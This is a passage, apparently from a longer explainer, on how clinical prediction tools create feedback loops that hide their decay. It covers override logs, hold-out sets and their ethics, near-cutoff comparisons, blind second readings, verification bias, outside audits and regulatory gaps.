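| Users check less | 100 | Half | 40 | 60 |
| The tool decays and users check less | 200 | A quarter | 40 | 160 |

The override rate falls from 8% to 4% in all three later situations, but the number of errors that reach patients ranges from 10 to 160. The last situation is the most worrying, and the automation-bias experiments suggest it is realistic, since people used to a reliable tool may not notice when it gets worse. A rising override rate is just as ambiguous, because alert fatigue can cause it as easily as a worse tool can.

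The hospital can tell these situations apart by having a colleague recheck recommendations that users accepted. Users accepted 960 in each of the three later situations. In a random sample of 200 of these, about two would be wrong if the tool had improved, 12 or 13 if users were checking half as much, and 33 if the tool had also decayed. Reading users' written reasons for overriding the tool would not reveal these differences, because it covers only the overrides.

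Records of what users do are more useful in combination with outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues argue that if clinicians follow most of a model's recommendations and the model appears to be getting less accurate, the hospital may be seeing the effects of successful treatment. A hospital can sometimes correct for those effects by turning the earlier formula round:

risk without treatment = share who fall ill ÷ (1 − share treated × reduction in risk from treatment)

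With 90% treated, an illness rate of 16.5% implies an untreated risk of 30%. With 35% treated, the same rate implies 20%, which reveals the hidden decay. This calculation requires knowing how well the treatment works. If the hospital believed that treatment cut the risk by a third instead of a half, it would calculate a fall from about 24% to 19% and underestimate the decay by half. The calculation also assumes, like the original example, that doctors treat flagged patients at random.

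An override log also doesn't record who was treated. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) distinguishes between using a model, deciding on a treatment and carrying it out. A doctor may accept a modified version of a recommendation, and a patient may never get a treatment the doctor ordered. To do the calculation above, the hospital needs to know which treatments patients received.

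### Withholding advice from a random sample

The most direct way to break a feedback loop is to hide the tool's output for a randomly chosen group of patients, called a hold-out set. These patients can have the same treatments as everyone else, but their doctors decide without seeing the score. Their outcomes show the risk under ordinary care, which is usually what the model is meant to predict. Hospitals can use these outcomes to check and retrain the model.

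Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply the idea to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Doctors prescribe aspirin to women with high scores. The aspirin lowers their risk, so a model retrained on those women could dangerously underestimate the risk for others like them. The researchers explain that women who had a score but no aspirin cannot adequately replace a hold-out set, because the score itself may be why they were not treated.

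A larger hold-out set gives a more accurate update but leaves more people without the score. Under some simplifying assumptions, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that if the set's size is well chosen, the total cost need only grow with the two-thirds power of the population. A population eight times as large would then have four times the total cost, or half as much per person. A national health service could therefore use hold-out sets at a much lower cost per patient than a single hospital could.

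Hiding warnings can still seriously harm individual patients. In the worked example, the hospital would need to hide about 190 warnings for a 10-point decay to equal three standard errors. If none of those patients were treated, about 26 more of them would fall ill (30% instead of 16.5%). Doctors would recognise and treat some of them without a warning, so the real harm would probably be smaller.

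The ethical objection to hold-out sets is that a doctor should use whatever information would help the patient, and the hospital is deliberately withholding some. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) accept that this can conflict with the individual patient's interests. They reply that without a hold-out set the model becomes less accurate for everyone, and the harm from bad scores keeps accumulating. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues similarly argue that a hold-out set limits the harm from inaccurate predictions to the people in it, while the alternatives spread that harm across the whole population.

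The reply is persuasive when withholding a score does little harm, or when nobody knows whether the tool helps. American clinics could have withheld the older mammography software from some women with little risk, since large studies had found hardly any benefit from it. The reply is much weaker for a sepsis alert that saves lives, because patients whose scores are withheld may die before the improved model can help them. Chislett and colleagues themselves say that a hold-out set may be unjustifiable, even with volunteers, if patients could come to direct harm.

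If patients are asked for consent, those who volunteer tend to differ from the rest, so a model retrained on their data may do badly for groups that seldom volunteer. Choosing whole hospitals or regions at random lets each doctor use everything available locally, but care then depends on where a patient lives, and the chosen places may not be typical. Simple random sampling gives the best data but, as Chislett and colleagues describe it, is done without patients' explicit consent.

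Doctors' adaptation also complicates hold-out sets. If doctors have lost unaided skill since the tool arrived, patients in the hold-out set will do worse than similar patients did before, and the tool will seem more valuable than it was at the start. Nurses who feel reassured when no warning appears could mistake a withheld score for a low one. The software should therefore show clearly that the score has been withheld, though even this might reassure some staff.

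Some study designs avoid withholding advice from patients whose risk scores are far above the cutoff for action. If a hospital acts on risks above 20%, it can compare patients who score 19% with those who score 21%. These patients should be similar except in how the hospital responds to them. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (2025) extends this approach to models that keep updating. Updating complicates the comparison because one patient's treatment can affect the next patient's score. The comparison measures the benefit of acting on scores near the cutoff, but it provides little information about patients at much higher risk, among whom over-trust hides the model's errors.

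To test whether a model helps patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues favour a trial that randomly assigns caregivers to work with or without the model and compares their patients' outcomes. Such a trial would have exposed the harm at the cancer centre. Balcarcel and colleagues caution that these trials are costly and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

### Blind second readings and outside audits

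In a blind second reading, a colleague rereads a random sample of cases without seeing the tool's output or the first doctor's decision. This leaves the patient's care unchanged. It works better for scans, where the answer is already in the image, than for forecasts, where the second reader can only make another prediction.

The sample has to include cases that the tool left unmarked. Doctors order a biopsy mainly when they or the tool have seen something suspicious, so a cancer that both miss is recorded as a healthy result. Statisticians call this verification bias, and Feng and colleagues describe it as perhaps the earliest known form of the feedback problem. If five women in every 1,000 have cancer and the tool misses one in five of those cancers, a colleague would have to reread about 1,000 mammograms to find one miss. Second readers who use the same tool every day may also have become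 worse at spotting cancers without it.

Hospitals can reduce the work by keeping a fixed set of old cases with known answers and running each new version of the tool on them. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends a similar check for AI systems that judge the output of other clinical AI, but warns that fixed cases cannot show whether a system is still reliable on current patients. It therefore recommends that clinicians also review new cases, including some the judging system accepted and some it rejected.

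Outside auditors can compare many hospitals and have less reason than the tool's maker to prefer favorable results. But an auditor who receives only predictions and outcomes would see 16.5% in both halves of the worked example, just as the hospital did. The auditor also needs to know which version of the tool was running, what it displayed, whether anyone saw it and which treatment followed. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking which patients AI predictions have affected.

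Regulators and professional guidelines do not yet require all of this. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring focuses on predictive accuracy. Balcarcel and colleagues note that TRIPOD+AI, a widely used guideline for reporting on prediction models, does not require developers to report how predictions and the treatments that follow might affect a model's later performance. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for models claimed to detect a patient's decline before doctors do. Developers would have to show that the model had not influenced care during the test, or keep a comparison group whose doctors did not see its signals.
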